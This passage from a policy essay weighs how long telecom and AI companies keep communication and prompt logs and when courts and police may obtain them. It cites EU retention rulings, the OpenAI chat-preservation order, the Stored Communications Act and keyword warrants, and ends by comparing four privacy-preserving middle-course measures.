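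Some of these arguments go too far. A registration rule could help solve more crimes without reducing their number, and faking a document takes effort and sometimes leaves evidence. But most of the benefit would come from checking businesses that buy internet calling in bulk, while most of the loss of privacy would fall on people who buy prepaid phones in shops. The FCC has asked whether to treat the two groups differently. It probably should, since it's reasonable to ask for documents from someone who wants to place 10,000 calls an hour.

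### Europe's limits on blanket retention

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications, but not the content, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in 2014 because it covered the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime.

In 2020 the court said governments may instead order companies to keep records about particular groups or places, or to quickly preserve existing records once a serious crime comes to light. Governments can also require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time, because an IP address is sometimes the only lead to an online offender. In April 2024, in a case about the French anti-piracy agency, the court allowed this IP address retention even for ordinary offences, as long as companies store the addresses so that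 no one can combine them into a picture of a person's life.

So an EU country could probably require an internet provider to record which customer had the IP address behind the Dana Whitlock e-mail account. It couldn't require every carrier to keep everybody's call records as a precaution. A law ordering AI companies to store all prompts would be even harder to defend, since the court struck down the old directive even though it didn't cover content. But these rulings limit what governments can demand. If a company chooses to keep chats, Europe's general privacy law applies, and it mainly requires the company to have a good reason and to delete the data when that reason ends.

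Australia, by contrast, requires phone and internet companies to keep data about communications, but not their content, for two years.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can order a company to keep records that its privacy policy says it will delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 they argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

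OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The order suspended this for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most API customers. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with a zero-retention agreement, so people on free accounts had less privacy than companies on Enterprise plans.

OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and made it break its promises to users. A few users tried to intervene, and one called the order mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description because she had told a company to save documents for a lawsuit and hadn't given the government anything. She had a point, but so did the user, because the order was the reason the saved chats existed, and OpenAI said it would open them only to meet legal obligations, which could presumably include a police warrant.

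The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The parties then negotiated an end to it, and OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats stopped on 26 September. It still had to retain what it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers identified. This targeted preservation is much closer to what the European court would allow, and it's hard to see why the case couldn't have started with it.

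The next dispute was over whether the publishers could read the chats themselves. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. When the publishers wanted the whole sample, OpenAI offered to search it for them instead, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample, and Stein affirmed the order in January 2026.

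Removing names protects people less than it seems to. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The ChatGPT sample went to lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order, which is much safer than publication, but the conversations are longer and more personal than searches.

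Nobody in the case was investigating a crime. If a company keeps logs to help the police, anyone who can persuade a court can also get them, including a business rival or a spouse in a custody fight.

### Does the law protect a prompt like an e-mail?

OpenAI requires a warrant before it hands over prompts, and federal agents have obtained warrants when they wanted prompts. No appeals court seems to have decided whether the law requires one. Much of the protection therefore depends on company policy and prosecutors' caution.

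The Stored Communications Act protects two kinds of service, and an AI company fits each of them imperfectly. The first kind lets users send and receive electronic communications. A chatbot does that in a sense, but there is no person at the other end, and a judge might doubt that Congress had messages to a machine in mind when it passed the Act in 1986. The second kind stores or processes data for the public, which fits a vendor that turns typed text into speech fairly well. But the Act protects content held by this kind of service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to look at it for other purposes. A company that trains new models on its customers' chats, or uses them to choose advertisements, may not meet that condition.

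Pfefferkorn's reading, that the Act covers AI companies, is the better one, mostly because the authorities would otherwise need a warrant for a paragraph in a draft e-mail but perhaps only a subpoena for the same paragraph in a chatbot window. Her reading has awkward consequences too. The Act lets companies give content to the authorities without a warrant only in limited situations, such as an emergency that threatens somebody's life, so a voice vendor that found the roofing script in its own logs might have to wait for a warrant even if it wanted to help. The Act also has no exception for civil subpoenas, which is hard to reconcile with an order to give 20 million chats to a newspaper's lawyers.

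The Constitution may require a warrant even if the Act doesn't, as *Warshak* held for e-mail and the Supreme Court held for phone location records. Prompts seem to be strong candidates for the same protection. But in February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data to the authorities. Privilege and the need for a warrant are separate questions, but a prosecutor could use the same reasoning to argue that prompts don't need one. The defence would answer that e-mail companies have similar policies, and that the provider's right to look at messages didn't decide *Warshak*.

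### Everyone who typed a phrase

Police can also ask a company which users typed particular words. After an arson in Denver killed five members of a family in 2020, investigators had no suspects, so they got a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for the house's address in the 15 days before the fire. The records led them to three teenagers. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, without deciding whether the warrant was valid. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a challenge to a similar search in December 2025, and the leading opinion found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. The US Supreme Court's geofence ruling six months later supports the opposite view.

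A home address is a good search term because few people look up any particular address. A phrase from a fraud script is usually much worse. Suppose the police asked OpenAI for every account that had typed "please send the payment before the weekend". If one weekly user in a million had typed it that month, the list would contain about 800 people, nearly all of them bookkeepers, landlords and small suppliers chasing invoices. Being on the list would be weak evidence against any one of them.

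OpenAI's rule against vague requests protects those people for now, but a judge could overrule it. They are certain to be protected only if the text doesn't exist, which may be the best argument against keeping prompts for a long time.

### Four middle courses

Several proposals are meant to keep most of the evidence while storing less information about uninvolved people. They can be tested against the facts, or alleged facts, of real cases.

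| Measure | Fake Biden calls | Pikesville recording | Maine ChatGPT warrant | Taipei romance ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention with quick preservation | Vendor's log survives if somebody asks by 19 February | Vendor's log lost, unless somebody found the vendor by mid-February | Works only if the chats were recent or the user hadn't deleted them | No effect |
| Identity checks for cloning real voices | Leads to the magician, who knew Kramer | Puts Darien's name on the account | No effect | No effect |
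| Fingerprints in place of stored outputs | Likely match, from the e-mailed file | Possible match, but splicing and added noise make it harder | Works for replies copied word for word | No effect |
| Independent approval of searches | A few days' delay | A few days' delay | A judge had already approved it | No effect |

None of these measures would have reached the Taipei ring, whose engineer allegedly built the voice changer himself.

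**Short retention with quick preservation** suits frauds noticed within days, like the one against the roofing firm. It works badly for investment and romance scams, which can go unnoticed for months.

It also requires the detective to know whom to ask. A shared channel might fix that. The police would send the voicemail to one place, and participating vendors would compare it with their recent clips. Any vendor with a match would preserve the record and disclose nothing until it received a warrant. Nobody seems to run such a channel for cloned voices, though the Industry Traceback Group does something comparable for calls. At Pikesville, where the principal denied the recording the next day, such a search might have led to the cloning account within days.

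If AI voice companies checked identity only when customers clone real voices, most customers would be unaffected. Someone using a stock voice to narrate an audiobook would stay as anonymous as they are now, while a customer uploading a sample of a person's speech would have to prove their identity. An outside firm could inspect the identity document and give the vendor only a name and a confirmation, so the vendor would hold no passport scans that could leak.

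Both the magician and Darien uploaded or chose a real person's voice, so both would have faced the check. It might have deterred them, which would have been better than tracing them. But investigators could already find Darien's name because he had reportedly paid through his own PayPal account, and they would have reached Kramer no faster through the magician than they did through Life. Professionals could get around the check with stolen documents or a stolen account, much as Storm-2139 used other customers' keys. The check also misses invented people, such as the women Anthropic found Claude playing on dating apps, because their voices and faces belong to no real person.

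Storing fingerprints instead of outputs protects people best if hackers get in. The vendor would delete the audio and text but keep a short numerical summary of each clip, linked to an account number. A thief would learn almost nothing from the summaries, and the police couldn't list everyone who had typed a phrase, because the vendor would no longer have the text. If investigators had the original file, as they did in New Hampshire, a match would be almost certain.

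A voicemail would be harder to match, because without the scripts the vendor would have no quick way to rule out the five or so false matches in the earlier example of 50 million clips. The vendor could keep the script for 30 days and the fingerprint for a year, which would at least cover frauds discovered quickly. Fingerprints work less well for chatbots, because changing a few words can defeat a strict match. Keeping only fingerprints would also leave the companies' own investigators without the text. Anthropic recognised the dating-app scheme by reading the studio's instructions and documents, which no fingerprint would have preserved.

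**Independent approval of searches** does not protect against leaks, but it hinders investigators the least. The Jäger design for call records already requires a separate authority's approval for each call before anyone can decrypt its record. For AI logs, a judge could approve a search in two steps. The company would first report only how many accounts matched, and would hand over names only if the judge then approved. The judge would allow a search that matched one account, but would ask the detective to narrow one that matched 800.
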